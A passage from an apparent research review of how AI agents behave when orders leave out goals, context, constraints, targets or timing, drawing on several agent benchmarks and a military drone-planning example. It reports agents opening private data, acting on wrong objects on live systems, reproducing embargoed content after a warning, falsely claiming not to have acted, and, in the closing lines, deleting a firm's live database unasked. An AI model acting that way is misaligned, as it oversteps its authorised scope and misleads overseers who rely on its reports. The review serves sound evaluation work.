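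Each run can earn two marks, completion and compliance. It earns the completion mark if the agent produced the required files or end state and took the required steps, and the compliance mark if the agent's log contains no forbidden action. A run succeeds only if it earns both. In the folder task, for instance, an agent that sets every permission correctly but also opens a private user profile earns only the completion mark, and one that asks what to do and then waits earns only the compliance mark. All seven versions use the complete version's answer key.

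| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
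| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

Each incomplete version lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so a few odd tasks can't account for the drop. The time limit can't account for it either, because success without the runs that timed out is 79.2% on the complete version, 13.2% with the goal missing and 20.9% with the context missing.

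A model's success rate on complete tasks was a poor guide to its success rate on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on the complete version, at about 84% across the four harnesses, but ranked fourth of the five models on the incomplete versions, at 17.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%. A headquarters that tested agents only on well-written orders could therefore choose one that does worse than others when orders leave out details.

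### When the goal is unclear

Agents with no goal mostly failed without doing damage. In 80.0% of these runs, the agent left the task unfinished but stayed within the limits.

An unfinished task doesn't necessarily mean that the agent asked for help. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. When the goal was missing, it left the task unfinished and stayed within limits in 112 of 141 runs, but it asked for information in 55 of those 112. At the river, an agent that stopped without asking would leave the drones on the ground, and the officer might find out only when no pictures arrived.

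The crossing order leaves out its purpose, but this is closer to an ambiguous goal than a missing one, because "screen" still tells the agent to do something. When the goal was ambiguous, the same pairing of model and harness used tools that served some other goal in 72.8% of runs, compared with 4.9% when the goal was complete. Across all models and harnesses, agents asked about an ambiguous goal less than half as often as about a missing one, perhaps because they already had a workable reading of it.

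That reading was sometimes right, which is why agents succeeded more often with ambiguous goals (25.0%) than with missing ones (12.5%). But agents that stopped to ask about a missing goal never got a reply, so their runs usually counted as failures. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent had asked something with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of that task. The success rate was then 36.6% with missing goals and 31.6% with ambiguous ones. By this estimate, agents would do slightly better with an order that obviously lacks a goal than with one that states it vaguely, provided that someone answers their questions.

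### When nobody states the limits

Agents given no constraints finished 77.5% of their runs, slightly more than agents given complete instructions. The agents without constraints stayed within the limits in 4.7% of their runs, but in none of the runs they finished.

It seems unfair to judge agents by rules they never saw, and in some tasks the instructions encouraged the violation. The complete version of a meeting-scheduling task forbids agents to open protected profiles and validation packets. It also describes the tools for opening them as unnecessary and as exposing private data. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings, then tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful." An agent that opened the profile was doing what the request suggested, so the zero doesn't cleanly measure what agents do when an order gives no guidance.

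The result still shows how much the agents' restraint depended on the wording of the task. In 33 of the tasks, both kinds of restricted tool were available in every version. On these tasks, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with complete instructions, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing ones. The work didn't require the sensitive data, since agents with complete instructions regularly finished without it. A cautious newcomer might have asked whether booking a meeting required a private profile, but agents asked for information or permission in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints.

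A supervisor who looked only at the finished work might not notice any of this. In a task that turned server logs into a report, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve byte-for-byte identical reports under complete or ambiguous constraints. But in one of the runs with ambiguous constraints it had opened an internal profile and a packet of secret security material, while in another it had opened neither. Likewise, reconnaissance pictures of the crossing could look the same whether or not the drone strayed over the border to take them.

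Answering the agents' questions would have raised success by an estimated 24.1 percentage points when goals were missing but only 3.2 when constraints were missing. Most of the difference comes from how often agents asked. With goals missing, they asked in 31.8% of runs, and an answer would have raised success in those runs by about 76 points on average. With constraints missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, and an answer would have raised success in those runs by about 65 points, so the gain across all runs is 0.049 × 65, or about 3.2. If every agent had asked, estimated success by the same method would be 76.5%, the rate with complete instructions.

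The estimate is probably generous because it assumes that the person's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. It also counts violations that came before the question as prevented, although an officer's answer can't undo them if, for example, a drone has already crossed a border.

### When several objects fit the description

The crossing order doesn't say which drones to use. Scheduling a flight changes a particular drone's record, so an agent that picks the wrong drone changes the wrong record. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running live software. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a service or rolling back a release. Each family is based on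 a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

Every family has 32 prompts, one for each combination of four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about its target, and two settings for how far any damage could spread. There are 2,208 prompts in total. The clearest level for the target gives the full name of one object, while the vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several. The files, the tools and the correct action never change.

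The agents worked in isolated test environments, and the researchers turned off the step in which a person approves each command. A program then compared the environment before and after the run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent took the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else.

Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with the clearest targets to 8.6% with the vaguest, and the share of runs in which it acted on a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues conclude that an agent can often work out a vaguely worded action if only one object fits the description, but can't work out which of several objects the user meant. In the crossing order, naming the drones might prevent more errors than replacing "screen" with a clearer verb.

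Only some agents became more cautious as the target grew vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness acted in 65.3% of runs with the clearest targets and 36.4% with the vaguest. The rate for DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode barely changed, falling from 82.9% to 81.3%.

### Two ways to count violations

The abstract of the UnderSpecBench paper says that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. According to the introduction, that range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

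| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Violated a boundary | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

It is useful to count violations both as a share of the orders an agent acted on and as a share of all orders. Haiku in Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4 each violated a boundary about 56% of the time when they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted far more often, so it would violate a boundary in about 46 of every 100 orders, compared with about 27 for Haiku. DeepSeek-v4 also had the most safe successes, so a buyer who counted only those would choose it.

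These figures don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote most of the prompts to be unclear and real operators often have a person approving commands. That approval may be a weak safeguard, though. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests.

### Differences in asking

The table also shows that how often an agent asked depended on both the model and the harness. Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after some analysis, a plan or a trial run that changed nothing, which happened in 25.7% of runs. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they didn't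 test this.

The gap between harnesses is even larger in AM-Bench. On its incomplete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 3.0% in one called OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A military buyer can't learn how often a model will ask in one harness by testing it in another.

In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more as the target became vaguer, but the pattern for the action was less regular. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can see several candidate objects and ask which one the user means, but a vague action gives it nothing definite to ask about. An agent with four drones in its roster could easily ask which one to use, but it may find it harder to ask about the purpose of an order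 to "keep the route open".

### When a mistake would do more damage

By the rule in the previous section, an agent should be more certain before acting when a mistake would do more harm. UnderSpecBench tested this by setting the same operation either in a contained area or on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and 64.0% when it was widespread. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%.

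The largest drop was five points, for the pairing of Codex-5.1-mini with OpenCode. This test was weaker than the one for targets because it had only two levels and only the prompt's wording signalled the danger. The agents may have missed that signal, but an officer's order, if it signalled danger at all, would usually do so in words too.

The kind of system made much more difference than the warning. When a task changed a single object, such as a code branch or a stored file, agents exceeded their authorized scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. The share was 59.8% for tasks that controlled live deployments and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, though Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate. In these last two categories, a change that looks local can affect everyone who relies on the same controls. Airspace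 is shared in a similar way, so an agent that reserves a block of it for the convoy's drones may ground another unit's helicopters, even if it has chosen the right drones.

### Sorting gaps by running the task again

Many gaps do no harm because the agent can fill them correctly from what it has. *LHAW* sorts harmless gaps from harmful ones by running the incomplete task several times. It uses 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work in a simulated company, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model picks out details in the original instructions and removes one or two of them. Other agents then attempt the result, normally three times, and the outcomes decide its label:

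| Label | What happens across the runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently |
| Benign | The runs succeed and all end the same way |
| New task | Every run fails the original task in the same way, but does what the shortened instructions ask |

The process produced 233 candidates from the office tasks and labelled 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. It favours details that seem important and hard to guess, so the 6% labelled benign is not an estimate of how many gaps are harmless in general.

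For the online-tool tasks, the labels matched later results well. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. With full instructions, the five models solved 87% to 100% of tasks. They solved 8% to 14% of tasks with outcome-critical gaps, 53% to 77% with divergent gaps and 90% to 100% with benign gaps. When the agents could ask a simulated user questions, they recovered much of the loss on the outcome-critical tasks.

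The averages over all tasks are less informative, because the researchers chose how many tasks got each label. Average success fell from 96% to 44% on online-tool tasks and from 91% to 73% on software repair tasks, but half of the online-tool tasks had outcome-critical gaps, compared with 31% of the repair tasks.

A label also depends on the model. On the software tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. So a headquarters that sorted its typical gaps this way would have to sort them again whenever it changed models.

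Three runs can't establish that a gap is safe. If a gap makes the agent fail one time in five, the agent will still complete three runs without a failure about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts also overstates the reliability of an agent that gets only one attempt in the field. Huang and colleagues reported that, on AM-Bench with the context missing, agents succeeded at least once in three tries in 34.3% of cases, but all three times in only 7.2%.

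Every model did worse when a second detail was removed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the online-tool tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% with two missing. By comparison, the crossing order is missing four details.

The type of missing detail also mattered. Opus solved 42.3% of the online-tool tasks that were missing a detail about the goal, 36.7% of those missing a constraint and 40.8% of those missing an input, such as the name of a file or database. It solved 91.7% of those missing background knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term, but there were only a dozen of these tasks. The higher rate may be because technical terms usually appear in a model's training data, unlike the name of a particular user's file.

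Replacing a detail with vague words did more harm than deleting it. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the candidates when the detail was deleted and 19.2% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. The researchers think that agents confidently settle on a meaning for a vague phrase but may notice when a detail is missing. This fits the AM-Bench estimate for goals but doesn't help with constraints, because agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about them, whether they were vague or missing.

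The researchers discarded the candidates labelled new tasks, but these may be the most worrying for an officer. In their example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users once the age range is removed. The shorter request looks complete, so an agent has no reason to ask about the missing detail. Removing a limit often has this effect. "Patrol the near bank of the river", for example, becomes "Patrol the river", which also reads as a complete order.

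### Matching the tests to the crossing order

| Gap in the order | Closest test | Result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ambiguous goals in AM-Bench | 25.0% succeeded | The reason for a task |
| Boundaries | Missing constraints in AM-Bench | 4.7% complied | Standing rules that apply to every order |
| Forces | Unclear targets in UnderSpecBench | Safe success among acting runs fell from 67.9% to 8.6% | A record that gives one clear but outdated answer |
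| Timing | None with separate results | – | Start, end and time zone |

The tests correspond only loosely to leaving the purpose out of an order. They remove the statement of what the agent should produce or do, while an order's purpose paragraph also explains why. An agent could know exactly which flights to make and still not know that the convoy matters more than the pictures. None of the three studies removed only the reason for a task.

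The AM-Bench figure for boundaries is probably worse than a well-run headquarters would see. Armies have standing rules on airspace, borders and the use of force, and a harness could add them to every order. An agent that always received a map of its unit's area would be in a situation closer to the complete version of the task, where almost every run complied. But precise orders aren't enough by themselves. In UnderSpecBench, 31.4% of the runs that acted went further than necessary even with the clearest targets.

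The forces gap is partly a different problem, because an agent reading yesterday's roster of four drones can't tell from it that one has moved. With "the old one", which fits several objects, a careful agent can see that it has to choose. The closest evidence concerns where agents look when the order doesn't name a source. In AM-Bench, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness consulted distracting sources, such as files from a neighbouring team or an archive, in 54.3% of runs with the context missing and 1.2% of runs with complete instructions. An agent that isn't directed to the live drone system may therefore settle for whatever list it finds, though these runs don't show how often it would trust an outdated list.

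### Timing

Ji and colleagues leave ambiguity about time to future work. *LHAW* treats deadlines and periods as one kind of constraint and reports no separate results for them.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested four models in conversations where a user returned after a break with a request that depended on the current date. The models could call a clock. They called it in 157 of 168 runs (93.5%) when the user's message left out the date, and in 30 of 168 (17.9%) when the message gave it.

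These agents noticed a missing detail and looked it up, and did much better than the agents whose tasks were missing constraints. But they only had to read a clock. The crossing order omits the time zone and the hour at which the convoy crosses, and a clock can't supply either. The models could probably have converted the time if they knew which zone the officer meant, since four of the five that the researchers tested correctly answered at least 69 of 70 questions about explicit dates.

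To test this gap properly, researchers would have to remove the start time, end time or time zone from an otherwise complete order and score the timing of the agent's actions.

### Models that nobody has tested this way

AM-Bench used the most recent models of the three benchmarks: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3. It used no Claude or Gemini models. UnderSpecBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and *LHAW* used GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

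None of these experiments covers the strongest models of November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) places Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra next behind Carbon. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a list of new models in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala.

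These models may handle gaps better, but their rankings aren't evidence that they do. In AM-Bench, success on complete tasks didn't predict success on incomplete ones. Tom's Hardware notes that Carbon also has the best score on a test of hallucination and factual recall, but such a test doesn't cover assumptions like the five-kilometre radius.

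## Experiments on whether agents notice what is missing

An agent that schedules the drones without mentioning the missing boundary may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed it and carried on. The officer sees the same schedule either way, but the remedies differ. If the agent missed the gap, something else has to find it, such as a program that checks every order for a time, a place and a unit. If the agent noticed it, a standing instruction to report gaps might be enough.

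In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of coding agents by the company Scale AI, some agents confidently held wrong beliefs and showed no sign of detecting a gap. Others expressed a lot of uncertainty but made the error anyway. To tell these failures apart, researchers can ask a model directly, measure its internal activity or read its written reasoning.

### Asking a model directly

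In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. One prompt asked the model to answer the question, and another asked whether the question was ambiguous. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, then checked whether each response to the first prompt included a clarifying question.

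These are the results for six of the models. The last column covers a repeat of the test in which the prompt also contained Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
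| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the models could identify a question as ambiguous when asked, but almost never mentioned the ambiguity while answering, which Su and Cardie describe as knowing without showing.

It is too strong to say that all of these models knew which questions were ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its verdicts carried hardly any information. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. The prompt may also have encouraged models to find ambiguity, since it defined the term at length and asked for a list of interpretations. In the first setting, models that answered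 were doing what the prompt requested.

The false alarms would be a problem in a headquarters. Suppose that 10 orders in 100 have a serious gap and the harness prompts a model with GPT-4o's error rates to check each one. The model would flag 8 of those 10, along with about 56 of the 90 orders without a serious gap.

The exact rates of asking are also uncertain. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, GPT-5-nano found an answer in 99.5% of responses, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. It should therefore have labelled at least 99% as answers and nothing else, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. Errors of that size are larger than most of the differences between models. (It is also unclear which Claude models took part, because one table lists version 4.5 where the text describes 3.5.)

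### More context, fewer questions

The Wikipedia passages raised the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made most of the models less likely to ask, though the models rarely asked even without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about roughly 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions without the passages and 2 with them.

Su and Cardie suspect that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. GPT-4o's judgments fit this, since it called fewer of both the ambiguous and the clear questions ambiguous when it had the passages. But its verdicts also became more accurate overall, with the gap between the two rates growing from 18 points to 27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called more of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when it had the passages, yet asked less often. So context can make a model better at judging whether a question is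 ambiguous while making it less likely to point out the ambiguity.

The models also differed from people in the kinds of ambiguity they reported. People often reported missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", whose answer could be a continent or a single battle. Models reported missing scope much less often than people did, and more often reported that several people or things shared a name. By analogy, an agent might be more likely to ask which crossing the officer means than how far beyond it the drones may fly.

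### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may differ between ambiguous and clear questions even when its answers don't. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, recorded the activity of three small open models as they read a question, before they wrote anything. A probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, identified ambiguous questions with 91% to 95% accuracy on the same collection that Su and Cardie used.

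The researchers then altered the activity while the models dealt with ambiguous questions that they normally answered outright. Depending on the model, 54% to 69% of the responses became refusals or requests for clarification. This suggests that the signal can influence behaviour but normally doesn't influence it enough.

However, the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as a year or the name of a league. A probe could score well by detecting the extra detail rather than the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions from another source, and it classified 89% to 98% of them correctly. This makes it less likely that the probe relied on a superficial cue, but doesn't rule it out.

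An internal signal of ambiguity can also be wrong. In an example from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model describes a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year as unambiguous, but calls the same question slightly ambiguous after the researchers strengthen the signal.

These results concern ambiguous details and may not carry over to missing ones. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) studied invented words that were either ambiguous or general. Its measurements suggest that models settle on one meaning for an ambiguous word but can leave a general word unspecified. If orders work the same way, a probe that detects the two readings of "screen" might not detect a missing end time.

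### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the task altogether. They took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in three text simulations: ALFWorld (moving objects around a house), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (buying products online). At each moment they replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept everything else, including the earlier actions, the current scene and the available commands. They asked the models for some analysis, then either one action or one question for the user. Each of five models responded ten times at each moment, for 20,000 responses in total.

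| Model | Acted in ALFWorld | Acted in ScienceWorld | Acted in WebShop | ALFWorld actions that acknowledged the missing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 96.4% |

The low figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek in ScienceWorld may be due to how the researchers counted requests for information. They included uses of a built-in command that displays the task, which account for roughly 93% of all such requests in that simulation. These models may be more willing to look something up than to ask a person.

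Some actions do little harm even when an agent has no task, such as opening a cupboard to see what is inside. Buying a curtain is harder to defend, but most models in the shop bought or selected something without knowing what the customer wanted.

GPT-5.6 Sol acted much more often when the next step was obvious from the scene, such as opening a closed safe it had just reached after picking up a phone. In household scenes, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious and 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. In ScienceWorld, the rates were 60.2% and 1.8%.

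The difference was much smaller in the shop, where the rates were 100% and 89.2%. This comparison is in one respect the most reliable, because the researchers fixed the two groups of scenes before collecting any responses. In the other two simulations, they settled the groups afterwards, with human review. The scenes may differ in ways other than the cues, so the figures show that cues and action are associated, but don't prove that the cues caused the action.

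### Aware and acting anyway

In many of the responses, the model acknowledged the gap and continued. DeepSeek acted in 960 of its WebShop responses, and in 920 of those it acknowledged that the requirements were missing. GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, labelled all 920 actions as dependent on those requirements. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page for curtains. Its analysis noted that no goal was stated, but treated its earlier guess as evidence that the customer required grey, and it bought the curtains.

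A planning agent could do the same with its own log. If it assumed a five-kilometre circle in the morning, it might see that circle in its context in the afternoon and mistake it for the officer's instruction.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never acknowledged the missing task, but it may have detected the omission without reporting it. Its analyses had a median length of only 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek. An officer who relied on the model's explanations would get little information from them.

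*AgentAbstain*, the study of when agents should hold back, found a similar pattern in more ordinary tasks. The 17 models it tested acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but correctly held back in only 59.1% of those they should not have. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. *AgentAbstain* reports that in 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output. The agents may not have recognized every warning they received, but in some cases they almost certainly did. GPT-5.4, for example, mentioned that a document was confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the protected content.

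In 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't, which is worse for a supervisor than the more common failures.

### How training might cause this

Liu and colleagues propose that training on recorded demonstrations teaches agents to continue without a task. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the next action in recordings of successful work. Suppose a recording shows a customer choosing a size, then a colour, then buying. The model can predict the purchase by checking the product against the customer's request, or by learning that customers usually buy once every option is selected. Both methods predict the recording equally well, so the training doesn't favour checking the request.

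To test this, the researchers fine-tuned seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on demonstrations with complete task descriptions. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. Over 800 training steps, the average weight per word of the task description fell overall, while the weight on the current scene rose.

Attention is an imperfect measure because information about the task can reach the model indirectly through later text, so the researchers also tested the model's behaviour. They replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong, such as asking for a red product when the recording selected a blue one, and counted how often the model repeated the recorded action.

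It did so more often after training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. In ALFWorld, the share rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Part of the rise could come from models learning to write valid commands, since an unreadable response can't count as a repeat. But the models had probably learned the format by step 20, and the share still rose between steps 20 and 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations.

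### Restating the task correctly and acting against it

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations in which GPT-5.4 repeated the task before every action, which might help if the problem is that models lose track of the task. Qwen3-8B's attention to the task still fell during training, and it repeated the recorded action more often.

In one case, a model was told to put two phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. It could have corrected the mistake later, and it was a small model, but the example shows that an accurate restatement doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. An agent could likewise give a perfect confirmation brief on the crossing order and then schedule flights that don't support the crossing.

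### A penalty for ignoring the task

The researchers also tried changing the training. Their method, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), compares how well the model predicts a recorded response under the original task and under a similar but different one. Prediction loss is a number that is higher when the model finds a response less likely. The method uses the ratio

ρ = loss under the different task ÷ loss under the original task.

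A model that uses the task should find the recorded response less likely when the task changes, which makes ρ larger. If ρ falls below its value at the start of training, ρ₀, the method adds a penalty of

0.3 × (log ρ₀ − log ρ).

Suppose ρ starts at 1.5 and training reduces it to 1.1. The penalty is then 0.3 × log(1.5 ÷ 1.1), or about 0.09. If ρ stays at 1.5 or above, there is no penalty. Measuring each example against its own starting point accounts for responses that suit both tasks.

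On types of task the models had not trained on, the penalty raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B also repeated the recorded action less often. Each success figure averages three training runs, and results for a single simulation often varied by several points between runs. The choice of replacement task also mattered, since random replacements gave about the same success as ordinary training.

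These gains come from tests with complete tasks, so they suggest that a model can learn to use the instructions it has better, but not that it would ask about an instruction it lacks. An agent trained this way might follow "stay on the near bank" more reliably and still invent a boundary when the order gave none.

It is also uncertain how far the explanation applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers could measure its responses but not its attention or how it changed during OpenAI's training. They present the training account as a possible explanation and don't fully explain why models come to rely more on the scene than on the task.

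### Other reasons why models guess

Su and Cardie attribute models' failure to mention ambiguity to the rewards used in training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer direct answers, models learn not to mention ambiguity. This is a plausible conjecture, but the paper includes no training experiment to test it.

The closest evidence comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking questions that were both necessary and complete, so that it couldn't score well by asking about everything. The model asked better questions and finished more tasks, including in fields this training hadn't covered. Rewards can therefore teach a model to ask, but this doesn't prove that ordinary rewards had taught it not to.

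Incentives in the prompt can also make a model guess more. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations from texts that sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. Adding a sentence that offered money for definite answers raised the share of unsupported labels from 17.0% to 29.3%. A sentence threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7%. The second result matters to anyone who writes orders, because demanding accuracy led to more guessing. However, the task was much simpler than planning, and the experiment changed only the prompt.

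Developers may also tell agents directly not to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes an optional instruction to choose the most reasonable assumption without asking a person to confirm it, and to document it after acting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has a sample instruction to prefer progress to clarification when a request is clear enough to attempt. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI's *prompt guidance* recommends that the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them as it continues, and describes a tool for asking the user questions while other work goes on. These documents don't show how OpenAI trains its models. But a headquarters that bought an agent with such an instruction in its harness might attribute the agent's failure to ask questions to a limitation of the model rather than to the instruction.

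Models may also lack practice at asking questions. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, suggests that they rarely see examples of follow-up questions, which require a conversation of several turns. Many tests don't allow such a conversation either. In AM-Bench, for instance, nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent gained nothing by asking.

That can't be the whole explanation, because agents often don't ask even when somebody would reply. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave agents partial or contradictory tasks instead of "xxxx". An agent that asked about a missing requirement received the full original task. The agents still made no request in 82.2% of the 2,250 episodes in which they could have asked.

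Not asking was sometimes reasonable. In ALFWorld, the researchers shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", and GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, compared with 94.7% with full instructions. In ScienceWorld, however, the full task might send hot materials to a red box and cool ones to a green box, while the shortened task mentioned only "the box". GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, although it could ask. In 62 episodes it succeeded with the full task but failed with the shortened one, and in 59 of those it made no request. When the researchers blocked requests, its success rate fell further, to 35.3%, so the few requests it made had helped.

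### What simulations can show about a staff agent

A staff agent might work with a full operational picture of maps, unit positions, recent reports and earlier orders. Some of that material, such as a map overlay marking the neighbouring unit's boundary, could legitimately fill gaps in an order.

The same picture would also contain many cues. If the log shows that drones flew over the crossing yesterday and the roster shows them fuelled and idle today, another flight looks like the natural next step, but neither fact shows that it would serve the officer's purpose. This is a reasonable concern because agents in the simulations acted on a suggestive scene without any readable goal, and question-answering models were less likely to ask when given retrieved passages.

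These experiments can't show how often a staff agent would guess silently. No officer sends "xxxx", and a model might treat it as a software fault in a game and carry on playing. The simulated agents chose from limited sets of commands, with no superior, no standing orders and nobody at risk. A headquarters would probably add rules about when to ask, and the agent would have far more text to search for an answer. These differences could make silent guessing rarer or more common.

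Researchers could adapt the task-replacement test by giving the agent the same operational picture twice and changing only the purpose of the order, from warning of movement to holding other traffic back. If the flight schedule stayed the same, the agent would be following the picture rather than the order.

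## Accidents and military trials

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Accidents like this happen in real work rather than in artificial tasks, but the public record is often just what one of the people involved chose to publish.

### A guess about a storage volume

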